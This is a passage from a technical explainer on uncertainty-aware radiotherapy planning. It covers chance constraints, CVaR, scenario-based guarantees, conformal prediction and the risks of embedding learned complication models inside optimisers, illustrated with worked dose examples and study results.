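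Needless organ dose is the hardest failure to notice, because the tumour is still well covered in every test when the set of errors is too large or the worst case is computed separately for each voxel. Planners see the excess dose only when they compare the plan with one made for a smaller set. In the lung study, the margin plan gave the left lung 2.2 Gy more than the robust plan and raised the lowest tumour dose by only 0.6 Gy.

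## Allowing failure with a stated probability

A minimax plan has to withstand every error in its set, however unlikely. A chance constraint instead sets a limit on how often a requirement may fail. Bao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, give the general form, which goes back to work by Charnes and Cooper in 1959:

P( f(u; X, Y) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − α

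Here u is the decision, X is what the planner knows, Y is what the planner does not yet know, and α is the allowed probability of failure. The function f is positive when the decision breaks the requirement. In radiotherapy, u is the list of beam intensities, X is the scan with its contours, and Y is the set of errors that will occur during treatment.

The van Herk margin recipe is designed to satisfy a chance constraint with an α of 10%, meaning that the coldest point of the CTV must receive at least 95% of the prescribed dose in at least 90% of patients. If a clinic treats 1,000 men, up to 100 of them may have a point in the CTV that receives less.

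### From a probability to a dose

The constraint is easy to apply if the dose follows a normal distribution. The dose that a voxel exceeds with probability 1 − α is then

mean − z × standard deviation

where z is 1.28 for α = 10%. Suppose the dose in a tumour voxel has a mean of 62 Gy over all possible errors and a standard deviation of 1.2 Gy. The voxel receives at least 62 − 1.28 × 1.2 = 60.5 Gy with a probability of 90%, so it meets a 60 Gy requirement at that level. The optimiser can work out the mean and standard deviation for any choice of beam intensities, and the resulting constraint is convex, which means that a solver cannot get stuck at a plan that is only locally the best.

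If the planner knows the mean and standard deviation but not the shape of the distribution, Cantelli's inequality still gives a limit:

P( dose ≤ mean − k × standard deviation ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

For an allowed failure probability of 10%, k is 3 and the guaranteed dose falls to 62 − 3 × 1.2 = 58.4 Gy, so the voxel no longer meets the requirement. No tighter bound is possible from the mean and standard deviation alone, because a dose of 58.4 Gy with probability 10% and 62.4 Gy with probability 90% has exactly these values.

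The cost of not knowing the shape grows quickly as the allowed failure rate falls:

| Allowed failure | Multiple, normal distribution | Guaranteed dose | Multiple, any distribution | Guaranteed dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 60.5 Gy | 3.00 | 58.4 Gy |
| 5% | 1.64 | 60.0 Gy | 4.36 | 56.8 Gy |
| 1% | 2.33 | 59.2 Gy | 9.95 | 50.1 Gy |

The modest assumption that the distribution has a single peak recovers much of the loss. A multiple of 1.86 is then enough at the 10% level, and the guaranteed dose is 59.8 Gy.

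### Protecting against a wrong distribution

Cantelli's inequality is a simple case of distributionally robust optimisation, in which the planner chooses a set of probability distributions and the plan must meet the chance constraint under every one of them. For Cantelli's inequality, the set contains all distributions with a given mean and standard deviation, including some very unusual ones.

Another choice is the set of distributions close to the observed data. One common measure of closeness, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the coldest point of a tumour must receive more than 60 Gy, and in ten simulated treatments it receives 59.5, 60.1, 60.4 and seven doses of 61 Gy or more, so one treatment in ten fails. If the set allows an average movement of 0.05 Gy, the ten doses can move by 0.5 Gy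 in total. That is enough to lower 60.1 and 60.4 to 60.0, so the worst distribution in the set has three failures in ten. The method therefore favours plans that pass by a wide margin.

The planner must choose the allowed distance. With a distance of zero, the plan relies completely on the data, and with a very large one, it comes close to the worst-case plans of the previous section. A clinic with few measurements needs a larger distance than one with many. Either clinic can check its choice on patients it kept out of the calculation.

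### How often a plan fails and how badly

A chance constraint limits how often a requirement fails but not by how much. In the two-beam example of the previous section, the nominal plan gives the tumour 60 Gy, or 42 Gy if the error occurs. If the error has a 5% chance and the clinic allows failure in 10% of patients, the nominal plan passes, and it would still pass if the affected patients received no dose instead of 42 Gy.

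Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over a stated worst fraction of cases, takes the size into account. Let the loss be the shortfall below 60 Gy, and let the clinic require an average shortfall of at most 3 Gy in the worst 10% of cases. The worst 10% consists of the 5% of cases with the error and another 5% without it. If the plan gives at least 60 Gy when nothing goes wrong, the second half has no shortfall, so the shortfall under the error can be at most 6 Gy. The tumour must then receive at least 54 Gy under the error and at most 66 Gy without it. The plan that meets both limits with the lowest organ dose has 40 units of beam A and 32.5 units of beam B:

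- without the error, the tumour receives 40 + 26 = 66 Gy
- with the error, it receives 28 + 26 = 54 Gy
- the organ receives 8 + 9.75 = 17.75 Gy

The organ dose lies between the 12 Gy of the nominal plan and the 21.25 Gy of the robust plan. The two kinds of limit also react differently when the estimated chance of the error changes:

| Chance of the error | Organ dose with a 10% chance constraint | Organ dose with the CVaR limit |
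|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.0 Gy | 12.0 Gy |
| 5% | 12.0 Gy | 17.75 Gy |
| 10% | 12.0 Gy | 19.5 Gy |
| 12% | 21.25 Gy | 19.5 Gy |

The chance constraint gives no protection against an error whose probability is 10% or less, and full protection just above that. If a clinic estimates the probability at 9% and the true value is 12%, its plan has no protection against an error more common than the clinic meant to allow. The CVaR limit tightens gradually, so a small mistake in the probability causes a small mistake in the plan.

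CVaR is also easier to optimise because it is convex whenever the loss is, while a chance constraint on a list of scenarios usually is not. For example, two plans may each fail in a different 10% of scenarios, and a plan halfway between them may fail in both sets, or 20% in total. But CVaR depends on the most extreme cases, which clinics know least about. The worst 10% of 1,000 simulated treatments is only 100, and a few very bad ones can dominate their average.

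### Tuning the probability in proton plans

Applying a chance constraint to a real plan is difficult because the dose near the edge of a target seldom follows a normal distribution. De Jong, Breedveld and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Proton Treatment Planning*, approached this by adjusting the multiple of the standard deviation separately for each voxel. They required, for example, that each tumour voxel receive less than 95% of the prescribed dose in at most 10% of error scenarios. The optimiser writes the 10th percentile of the dose in voxel i as

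E[dᵢ] − δᵢ × SD[dᵢ]

where E is the mean and SD the standard deviation. For a normal distribution, δᵢ would be 1.28 everywhere. Here the software starts from a plan with an ordinary margin, samples many error scenarios, finds the true 10th percentile in each voxel and calculates the δᵢ that reproduces it. It then optimises the beam intensities with these values fixed. The new intensities change the dose distribution, so the software moves only a fifth of the way towards them, samples again and updates δᵢ. It repeats these steps until the percentiles stop changing.

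Every update needs thousands of dose distributions, far too many to compute directly. The investigators therefore built a surrogate, a fast approximation of the dose calculation, using a polynomial chaos expansion, which writes each entry of the dose matrix as a sum of polynomials in the errors. Building it took 1,637 real dose calculations, but the software does this only once per patient because the surrogate does not depend on the beam intensities. *Towards clinically feasible iterative probabilistic treatment planning of IMPT*, a Delft master's thesis by Mastrogianni (2021), reports that a surrogate of this kind can simulate 100,000 complete treatments within minutes, with a statistical error below 0.3%.

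De Jong and colleagues tested the method on simple shapes in a simulated block of water, with a standard deviation of 3 mm for position errors and 3% for range errors. In one test, a spherical tumour with a prescription of 60 Gy lay diagonally next to a spherical organ. The investigators adjusted minimax plans until they matched the probabilistic plan either in tumour coverage or in organ dose:

| Comparison | Probabilistic plan | Minimax plan |
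|---|---|---|
| Matched coverage: chance that the hottest 2% of the organ exceeds 30 Gy | about 7.5% | about 22.5% |
| Matched organ dose: chance that 98% of the tumour receives more than 57 Gy | about 77% | about 6% |

The minimax plans extended the dose furthest in directions where a large shift and a large range error occur together. Such combinations are unlikely, but a minimax optimiser gives them the same importance as any other scenario.

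The second shape was a horseshoe-shaped tumour around a spinal cord. The investigators set the maximum probability that a voxel of the cord would exceed 54 Gy at 10%, 5% or 2%, and the highest probabilities in the finished plans were close to or below these limits. This is good evidence that the tuning works. But the plans would be unacceptable in a clinic. The cord limit had priority, and the 10th percentile of D98% (the dose that at least 98% of the tumour receives) was only about 30 Gy. The minimax plans were similarly poor on this measure.

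The main drawback was computing time. Both methods took a few hours for the spherical cases. For the horseshoe, the published version of *Probabilistic proton treatment planning* (2026) reports 7.5 to 11.5 hours for the probabilistic plans and 9 to 20 minutes for the minimax plans. Real patients have many more voxels, so the paper suggests applying the constraint only to voxels at the edge of the target or to a random sample of voxels.

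### Simulating whole courses of treatment

The water tests included only systematic errors. A plan for 35 sessions should also account for random errors, which means simulating whole courses of treatment. For 1,000 courses, that would take 35,000 dose calculations at every step of the optimisation. *Percentile-based probabilistic optimization for systematic and random uncertainties in radiation therapy* (Fredriksson, Engwall and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by computing the dose for a fixed grid of shifts, 33 in its photon case. The software gives each simulated session the dose from the nearest grid point, then adds up the doses.

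For each clinical goal, the optimiser ranks the 1,000 simulated courses, discards the worst 10% and improves the rest, giving most weight to the poorest. In a prostate case, this raised the chance of meeting the goals for the organs by an average of 13.3 percentage points over a plan with a 7 mm margin. In a brain case with the target next to the brainstem, the chance that 95% of the target would receive at least 57 Gy was 88%, compared with 22% for a minimax plan.

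The brain result probably overstates the benefit, because the minimax plan used a standard shift of 3.4 mm that may have been larger than this patient needed. *Percentile-based probabilistic optimization* (de Jong, Breedveld and colleagues, 2026, led by a different de Jong) made a stricter comparison in 12 head and neck patients. This follow-up study adjusted the minimax shift for each patient until both plans had the same probability of meeting the main goal. The required shifts were mostly around 2 mm.

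The gains over these better minimax plans were small. The near-maximum dose to the jaw fell in seven of eight patients with throat cancer, by a median of 0.70 Gy across all eight. The mean dose to the other organs fell by a median of 0.15 Gy. The three patients compared who had cancer behind the nose, where tiny organs such as the optic nerves limit the dose, showed no consistent gain. The probabilistic method also took about eight times as long. Much of the benefit of probabilistic planning therefore seems to come from measuring the probability and adjusting the plan to it, which a clinic can do with the minimax software it already has.

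The follow-up also found the weakness expected from the two-beam example. Both sets of throat plans had the same coverage at the 10th percentile, but the probabilistic plans had slightly worse coverage below it. The optimiser discards the worst 10% of courses, so that goal doesn't stop it from making them even worse, whereas a CVaR limit on them would.

### How many scenarios a guarantee needs

A failure rate estimated from simulations has a sampling error. If a plan fails in 10% of cases, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 scenarios and about 1 point with 1,000. The larger problem is that the optimiser fits the plan to the scenarios it used, so the plan tends to do worse on new ones.

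The scenario approach gives a guarantee that allows for this. The planner draws N scenarios at random and requires the plan to meet every constraint in all of them. If the problem is convex and has n adjustable quantities, the probability that the finished plan's true failure rate exceeds α is at most

Σ C(N, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to n − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. The reasoning is that at most n of the scenarios determine the best plan, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. Each additional adjustable quantity allows the plan to fit one more scenario too closely.

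For the two-beam plan, 64 scenarios are enough to be 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 10%. A plan with 1,000 beamlets needs about 10,700 scenarios, and one with 10,000 beamlets needs about 102,000. The formula holds for a distribution of any shape, provided the scenarios are drawn from the true distribution. Its main weakness is that it is conservative, because in practice far fewer scenarios than there are beamlets may determine the plan, and because the plan has to pass in every sampled scenario although the clinic would accept some failures.

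Checking a finished plan on fresh scenarios takes much less computation, because the number needed does not depend on the number of beamlets. If a plan passes in all 44 of 44 fresh scenarios, the clinic can be 99% confident that it fails in at most 10% of cases, since 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 1%. A 5% limit requires 90 scenarios, and a 1% limit requires 459. This test rejects many acceptable plans. For example, a plan that fails 8% of the time has only a 3% chance of passing all 44 scenarios. With 1,000 fresh scenarios, the clinic can accept up to 78 failures and still be 99% confident that the plan fails in at most 10% of cases.

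Fredriksson and colleagues optimised a prostate plan to deliver the full target dose with a probability of 90%, then checked it on 1,000 new simulated courses. The whole target received the full dose in only 72% of these courses, although 99.8% of the target received nearly the full dose in 97%. The researchers list several possible reasons, including the limited number of simulated courses and different dose calculations in the two steps. They also point out that a tiny difference in dose can change the result of a pass-or-fail criterion. A clinic should therefore report the probability it measures on new scenarios instead of the one requested in the optimisation.

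### When the stated probability is misleading

Testing a plan on fresh scenarios, however many, cannot reveal that the assumed distribution is wrong if the scenarios come from that same distribution. The three planning studies above sampled position errors, and range errors in most of the proton cases, from normal distributions with a mean of zero, and tested the plans on scenarios from the same distributions. None of them simulated changes in anatomy or errors in the contours. A stated 90% is therefore the probability of success only if those assumptions hold. If the contours are wrong, the true probability could be far lower.

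Even the right type of distribution can have the wrong width. In the voxel with a mean of 62 Gy, the dose falls below 60.5 Gy in 10% of cases if the standard deviation is 1.2 Gy. A clinic that measures its errors in 20 patients estimates the standard deviation with a standard error of about 16%. If the true value is 16% higher than the estimate, the failure rate is 13.5%. Fredriksson and colleagues suggest including errors with different distributions in both the optimisation and the test. A distributionally robust plan formally allows for a range of distributions.

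Another fault is that a plan can meet each of several constraints with high probability but meet all of them together less often. Five goals that each have a 90% chance of success succeed together in 59% of cases if they are independent, and in as few as 50% if the failures never coincide. In the spherical test without an organ or range errors, de Jong and colleagues aimed for a failure rate of at most 10% in each tumour voxel. The coldest voxel received 57 Gy or more in only 64.7% of scenarios, because different shifts underdose different sides of the target. The van Herk criterion avoids this problem because it applies to the coldest point, and so to all the voxels at once.

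Planners can limit the chance that any goal fails by dividing the allowed failure probability among the goals. With five goals and 10% allowed in total, each goal may fail in 2% of cases. This keeps the total within 10% however the goals are related, but it is stricter than necessary if they tend to fail together. Fredriksson and colleagues instead add up the penalties for all the goals in each simulated course before ranking the courses, so the optimiser has to do well on every goal in the same 90% of courses.

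Finally, a guarantee for a whole population can hold even if the method usually fails for one group of patients, such as those with unusual anatomy in the earlier margin example. A 10% limit would allow a clinic to underdose every patient in a group that makes up 8% of the total, as long as it underdosed no more than 2% of the others.

Optimisation can concentrate failures in one group of patients. If a clinic looks for the rule with the lowest average organ dose that still fails in at most 10% of patients, accepting failures in the patients who need the widest margins lowers the dose most. The clinic can prevent this by setting a separate limit for each group, but it then needs enough patients in each group to check the limit. To be 99% confident that the failure rate in one group is below 10%, it would need 44 patients from that group with no failures.

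Separate limits also protect only the groups that someone has thought to define. A CVaR limit over the whole population gives other groups some protection, because a large underdose counts against the plan or rule whichever patients receive it. The 8% group makes up at least 80% of the clinic's underdosed patients, so a limit on the average shortfall in the worst tenth would mostly limit that group's shortfall.

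## Putting a learned model inside an optimiser

The probabilities in the previous section depend on an assumed distribution of errors, and a clinic rarely has a good reason to assume a particular one for a machine-learning model. Conformal prediction doesn't need this assumption. It uses any model's errors on held-out cases to put a range around each new prediction, and the range contains the true value with a stated probability. The guarantee applies to new cases that resemble the held-out ones, so it can fail badly when an optimiser chooses the plan, because optimisation favours plans whose risk the model underestimates.

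### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a network predicts the mean dose that a patient's rectum will receive over the whole treatment. The developers keep 19 patients out of training, run the network on them and subtract each prediction from the dose that the patient received. In order, the errors in gray are:

−2.1, −1.6, −1.2, −0.9, −0.7, −0.4, −0.2, 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6, 3.4

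For m held-out patients and an allowed failure probability α, the method takes the error with rank

k = (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up

With α = 10%, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th error is 2.6 Gy. If the network predicts 30 Gy for the next patient, the upper limit is 32.6 Gy.

The new patient's error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20 errors. It exceeds the 18th-smallest held-out error only if it takes one of the last two places, so the limit holds with probability 18/20, or 90%. This argument works for any error distribution and any model, although a poor model produces a wide range. It requires the new patient and the held-out ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new scanner or a new type of patient breaks that condition.

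A 90% limit requires at least nine held-out patients, and a 99% limit requires at least 99. The stated probability is an average over all the groups of patients that the developers might have held out. With one particular group of 19, the true coverage of a 90% limit typically differs from 90% by six or seven percentage points, and with 1,000 by about one. The probability is also an average over patients, so the limit may fail much more often for a small subgroup with unusual anatomy.

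A common refinement adapts the width to the patient. The developers train a second model to estimate the size of the first model's error, divide each held-out error by its estimated size, and rank the scaled errors. If the 18th scaled error is 1.3 and the estimated error for a new patient is 4 Gy, the limit is 5.2 Gy above the prediction.

### From a range to a robust plan

A conformal range can serve as the uncertainty set in the minimax planning described earlier. In the two-beam example, suppose a model predicts how much dose beam A will lose in each patient. The robust plan gives the organ 19.5 Gy if the patient's conformal limit is a 20% loss, and 14.25 Gy if the limit is 10%. In at least 90% of patients the true loss is within the limit, so the tumour receives its minimum dose.

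Optimisation does not weaken this guarantee, because the loss in beam A is a property of the patient and is the same for every plan.

Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, call this approach ConfRO, for conformal robust optimisation. They derive how much the objective worsens per unit of extra reliability, which is the worsening from making the range slightly wider divided by the density of errors at its edge. In the two-beam example, widening the range from 20% to 30% adds 1.75 Gy to the organ's dose. If this raises coverage from 90% to 95%, each percentage point adds 0.35 Gy. If errors of that size are rare and coverage rises only to 91%, a single point adds the full 1.75 Gy.

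One test of ConfRO used a knapsack problem, in which the optimiser buys items on a fixed budget and a model predicts each item's value. With a 90% target, the sets contained the true values 89% of the time. The purchases were worth 23.2% to 97.7% more than those of two robust methods that build their sets from similar past cases. But trusting the predictions without protection gave an average value of 1,311, compared with 1,293 to 1,311 for the three versions of ConfRO, so in this problem the protection lowered the average value slightly or not at all.

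### Sets shaped by the decision

Two sets with the same coverage can lead to very different decisions. If underdosing the tumour is much worse than overdosing it, a set that extends far towards overdose does little harm, but one that extends equally far towards underdose forces a cautious plan.

Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, fit the shape of the uncertainty set to the decision. Their set is a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. An optimiser adjusts the directions of the sides on one batch of data to minimise the worst-case cost. This tuning would make the set too small for new cases, so they choose its final size using a second batch.

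One of their tests used data on buildings. A model predicts a building's heating and cooling loads, and the decision divides a budget between the two. The figures are averages over 80 random splits of the data, with a coverage target of 90%:

| Set | Area | Worst-case cost | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box with equal sides | 0.87 | 0.386 | 0.038 |
| Box with a separate range for each load | 0.81 | 0.279 | 0.047 |
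| Small discs around sampled outcomes | 0.44 | 0.302 | 0.050 |
| Learned polyhedron | 1.15 | 0.236 | 0.056 |

The learned set has the largest area and the lowest worst-case cost, so a smaller set is not necessarily better. But it has the highest average regret of the four, meaning the extra cost compared with the best decision in hindsight. The method therefore suits a user who needs a good guaranteed result more than a good average one. It took an average of 14 minutes per run, while the boxes took a fraction of a second.

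A set with 90% coverage also leaves 10% of outcomes outside it, and ordinary robust optimisation ignores them. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, add a penalty for those outcomes. For an action with a worst loss of L_in inside the set and L_out outside it, the worst possible expected loss is

L_in + α · [L_out − L_in]₊

Their main test uses chest X-rays. A network returns a set of possible diagnoses, and the decision is whether to do nothing, give antibiotics, quarantine the patient or order more tests. Suppose the set contains only "normal". If that is correct, doing nothing has a loss of 0 and testing has a loss of 6. In the high-stakes version, doing nothing for a patient with pneumonia or COVID-19 has a loss of 100. With α = 10%, the formula gives doing nothing an expected loss of 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. The expected loss of testing stays at 6,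 because testing has an even lower loss if the patient is ill. The best action is therefore to test, even though the set contains no disease. With α = 5%, doing nothing has an expected loss of 5 and becomes the best action.

Over 20 random splits, Wang and Dobriban's method almost eliminated the worst mistakes in the high-stakes version. A rule that considered only the outcomes inside the set got sharply worse as α increased. When the largest loss was 10, the two methods had similar worst-case risks. The formula assumes 90% coverage for every individual patient, which conformal prediction generally cannot ensure, so the evidence that the method helps in practice comes from these experiments.

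### When the plan changes the prediction

A patient's risk of a complication depends on the dose, so it changes with the plan. To keep that risk below a limit, an optimiser needs a formula for it. In a learned constraint, a trained model provides that formula.

*Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues, 2021) describes how to translate common learned models into a form that standard solvers accept. In a decision tree, each path from the root to a final prediction is a list of linear limits, such as "mean dose to the left gland at most 18 Gy". The solver has to choose a path whose prediction is low enough and obey its limits. In a typical neural network, each unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, and a yes-or-no variable in the optimisation problem records which. The accompanying software, OptiCL, builds these formulations automatically.

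When a learned model is inside an optimiser, the solver can find inputs on which the model is wrong. As the first section showed, the plan with the best of several unbiased predictions looks better than it is, on average. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, after a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. If ten plans all have a true complication risk of 20%, and their independent predictions have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the lowest prediction will be about 4.6 points below the true risk on average. With 100 such plans, it will be about 7.5 points below.

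The curse does no harm if the clinic only wants the best of the ten plans, since all are equally good, but it matters when the plan has to stay under a limit. If the limit is 17%, each plan has a 16% chance of passing by mistake, but there is an 82% chance that at least one does, in which case the optimiser returns a plan that passed by mistake.

A conformal margin does not solve the problem. A margin of 3.8 points covers the error in 90% of individual plans, but it covers the winning plan only if all ten errors are within it, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Covering the winning plan 90% of the time would take a margin of 6.9 points. In practice, similar plans have similar errors, so a thousand candidates have fewer than a thousand independent errors, but nobody knows the effective number in advance.

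### Coverage at the decision the optimiser returns

The selected risk is the probability that the decision an optimiser returns breaks the true requirement. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* that coverage on random inputs does not bound this risk.

Their counterexample has two adjustable quantities, u and v, each between 0 and 1, which can stand for scaled doses to two parts of an organ. The true requirement is u + v ≤ 1, but the learned model omits u, so the learned requirement is only v ≤ 1. The model's error is therefore u, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on plans drawn at random. Adding a margin that covers the error on 90% of random plans, about 0.9, tightens the learned requirement to v ≤ 0.1.

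Every planning problem in the example rewards a high v, so the optimiser always returns v = 0.1. Some problems also reward a low u, so the optimiser returns u = 0, the total is 0.1 and the plan is safe. The others reward a high u, so it returns u = 1, the total is 1.1 and the plan breaks the requirement. If 70% of the problems reward a high u, the selected risk is 70%.

Raising the coverage to 99% still leaves the total at the unsafe corner too high, at 1.01. The excess shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, so in this example a larger margin reduces the size of the failures but not their frequency.

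Thind and colleagues also measured the effect on three standard engineering problems: a methane reactor, a chemical plant and the water network of Hanoi. A simulator can check the true requirement in each case, such as a minimum water pressure at every junction. They solved 200 problems with different objectives in each of five runs, with and without a conformal margin:

| Problem | Violations without a margin | Violations with the margin |
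|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Chemical plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

On random inputs, the same margins covered between 88.9% and 94.0% of cases, as they should. In six of the 15 runs, the margin slightly increased the number of violations.

The models' training probably explains part of this result. The investigators fitted each model to overestimate the constraint at most of its training points, so only a small margin was needed to reach 90% coverage. In two runs the margin was negative, which loosened the requirement.

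A separate experiment, with other models on the first two problems, measured coverage directly. Coverage of random inputs was between 89.5% and 99.0% in all 30 runs. At the returned decisions it was below 90% in 26 runs, and in the worst run it was 17%. The investigators also sampled random points about as close to the edge of the permitted region as the returned decisions. In almost every run where a comparison was possible, the margin covered these points better, by 12 to 70 percentage points. The optimiser had therefore found places where the models were worse than elsewhere near the edge.

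Adding a penalty that pulled the solutions towards a safe point raised coverage at the returned decisions to 100% in 28 of the 30 runs. Asking for 99% coverage instead of 90% was less successful. It protected the returned decisions of one type of model but made the objective values about 20% to 26% worse, and the neural networks' coverage still fell short by 3 to 23 points.

Statisticians often correct for a mismatch between calibration data and new cases by giving more weight to the calibration points that resemble the new cases. Thind and colleagues show that this correction cannot be used when the learned constraint is what stops the optimiser. The returned decision then lies exactly on the boundary of the permitted region, where a random calibration point has zero probability of landing, so there are no suitable calibration points to reweight.

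### Calibrating on returned decisions

Their remedy is selected-risk calibration, which tests the margin on the decisions that the optimiser returns:

1. Draw several separate batches of planning problems from the kinds that the optimiser will face in use.
2. Propose several margins of different shapes, for example a constant one and one that grows where the model is less certain, and adjust their sizes until they all cost the same on the first batch.
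3. Solve the second batch with each margin, check every returned decision against the true requirement, and keep the margin with the fewest violations.
4. Fix that margin, solve a third batch and count the violations again.

The number of violations counted in the last step decides whether the margin gets a certificate. Thind and colleagues set a target of 12% and used 300 problems, so a margin that just misses the target would produce about 36 violations. They certified a margin only if it produced 19 or fewer. The threshold is strict because they tested 40 margins and allowed a 5% chance that any certificate was wrong, which leaves 0.125% for each margin. If they had tested only one margin, they could have accepted up to 26 violations.

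The last step resembles the check on fresh scenarios in the previous section, except that each trial is a complete optimisation. The optimiser can therefore exploit the model just as it could in use.

Thirty of the 40 margins were retested on 200 new problems each. The 22 certified margins had violation rates of at most 5.0%, and the eight rejected ones had rates of 13% to 20%. This is good evidence that the certificate is reliable on these problems.

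The certificate requires many checks. For one cost level, the procedure evaluated the true requirement 1,800 times: 1,500 to choose among five margins and 300 to certify the winner. The certificate also covers only the tested mix of problems. If 5% of future problems were of a different kind, the guaranteed failure rate could rise from 12% to 17%. Within the mix, one type of problem could fail far more often than average, as with small groups of patients in the earlier sections. Changing the solver or its settings would require a new certificate. Like a chance constraint, the certificate limits how often a decision fails but not how badly.

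### Trust regions, ensembles and C-MICL

Other methods try to make learned constraints safer without checking returned decisions against the true requirement. Maragno and colleagues proposed two of them.

A trust region keeps the optimiser near the data. In its basic form, it requires each new decision to be a weighted average of past decisions. It does not help if the model is wrong within that region. In the two-corner example, the data fill the whole square, so the trust region excludes nothing. It can also sacrifice a lot of objective value. For the reactor and the chemical plant, Thind and colleagues found that even the trust-region setting that lost the least objective value lost more than the maximum they allowed for the other methods.

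An ensemble consists of several models, each trained on a different random sample of the data, and a decision has to be safe according to most of them. This works if the models err in different places. If they all omit the same variable, they will all predict that the same unsafe decision is safe. An ensemble also makes the optimisation problem larger, because it has to include every model.

Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, introduced a third method, C-MICL. It puts a conformal margin, scaled by a second model's estimate of the error, into the optimisation. It guarantees that a decision that satisfies the learned constraint also satisfies the true one with probability at least 90%.

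The proof assumes that, among decisions with the same true status, whether a decision passes the learned constraint is independent of whether its conformal range contains the true value. This is a strong assumption, because an unsafe decision can pass only if its range misses the true value. The two events are therefore dependent for unsafe decisions unless none of them passes. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption could fail, but argue that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

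Experiments have given conflicting results on how much this matters. Ovalle and colleagues used C-MICL to solve 100 versions of the methane reactor problem, and at least 90% of the decisions met the true requirement with each of four types of model. Objective values were about 7% worse than with the other methods. On the same reactor, Thind and colleagues found that 33% of C-MICL's decisions broke the requirement. The two groups trained their models differently and drew their objectives from different distributions. Because such differences can raise the failure rate from 10% or less to 33%, C-MICL needs testing in each new application.

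Thind and colleagues also compared the methods at equal cost, without the certification step. These are the violation rates when each method gave up as much objective value as C-MICL does at its published setting:

| Method | Methane reactor | Chemical plant | Hanoi water network |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-MICL | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| Ensemble | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| Trust region (a box around the data) | 28% | 26% | 20% |
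| Correction fitted to returned decisions | 7% | 8% | 10% |

The correction fitted to returned decisions did well on all three problems. The ensemble was slightly better on the water network, where the learned model was already very accurate. With only a quarter of this budget, every method had violation rates of 18% or more, and on the reactor the fitted correction failed in 42% of cases. With every method, improving safety worsened the objective value.

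If the true requirement can be calculated reliably during planning, the simplest protection is to run that calculation on the decision the optimiser returns. In dose mimicking, a network proposes a dose, but the software uses physics to calculate the dose of the finished plan, so an impossible prediction will be detected.

### Complication models inside treatment planning

No such calculation exists for complications. In 2024, Maragno, Buti and colleagues applied constraint learning to radiotherapy by turning models of radiation side effects into constraints that cap the predicted risk. *Comparing local and global optimization reveals untapped hybrid potentials* (Ortkamp, Leininger and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach, using OptiCL, with a faster program, pyanno4rt. OptiCL searches for the best plan overall, whereas pyanno4rt improves a plan step by step and may stop at one that is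 only locally best.

They planned photon treatment for eight patients with head and neck cancer and proton treatment for seven with lung cancer. For each patient, they used both programs to make a conventional plan and three plans guided by different complication models. The models predicted lasting dry mouth in the head and neck patients and lung inflammation in the lung patients. Four of the 120 plans failed to produce a usable result.

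The two programs produced similar doses. OptiCL's predicted risks averaged 0.08 percentage points lower in head and neck cancer and 1.73 points lower in lung cancer, but OptiCL usually took ten to a hundred times as long.

These risks were predicted by the same models that steered the optimisation. Ortkamp and colleagues say so, and they do not claim that a plan with a lower predicted risk is better for the patient. Any study that replans past patients on a computer has the same limit, because no patient received the new plans, so nobody can observe their true risk.

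The study's own models show that a predicted risk can be no better than a guess. Developers often measure a model's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who had the complication than to one who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and four of the seven models scored between 0.37 and 0.51 on held-out patients. One lung model had an AUC of 0.85 on its training data and 0.37 on held-out data, probably because it had 73 patients and dozens of input variables. The investigators kept the weak models because they wanted to compare the programs, and any model would do for that.

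A more powerful optimiser has no clear advantage when the model is weak. For one lung patient, a neural network with an AUC of 0.46, which is worse than chance, predicted a risk of 42.7% with the pyanno4rt plan and 35.0% with the OptiCL plan. That difference gives no information about which plan is safer.

In another example, a faulty model had learned that a higher dose to the left parotid, one of the main saliva glands, reduces the risk of dry mouth. Its coefficient was −0.04, so each extra gray lowered the predicted odds of dry mouth by about 4%. Both programs raised the dose to the gland above the recommended limit of 25 Gy, and the predicted risk fell from 48.2% to 35.5%. If that gland alone accounted for the change, its mean dose must have risen by about 13 Gy. A later section discusses how a model can learn such a relationship from real patients.

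pyanno4rt exploited a decision tree less obviously, by finding a plan with a predicted risk of exactly zero. A tree predicts zero when none of the training patients in a group had the complication, and such groups can be small. Seeing no complications in a group of 20, for example, is still compatible with a true risk of up to 14%.

Selected-risk calibration would be hard to apply here because the true requirement is a limit on risk, and a clinic can observe only whether each patient develops the complication. It can therefore compare predictions with results only across a group. If 300 patients received optimised plans with a predicted risk of 15%, about 45 should develop the complication, give or take six. A count of 70 would show that the optimiser had exploited errors in the model, but only after the patients had been harmed.

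A check that takes less work is to assess the finished plan with a second model, trained on different patients and kept out of the optimisation. In the example with ten equal plans, an independent prediction for the winning plan would be correct on average, because that prediction's errors did not influence the choice of plan. The check would miss any fault the two models share, such as one both learned from the same planning habits.

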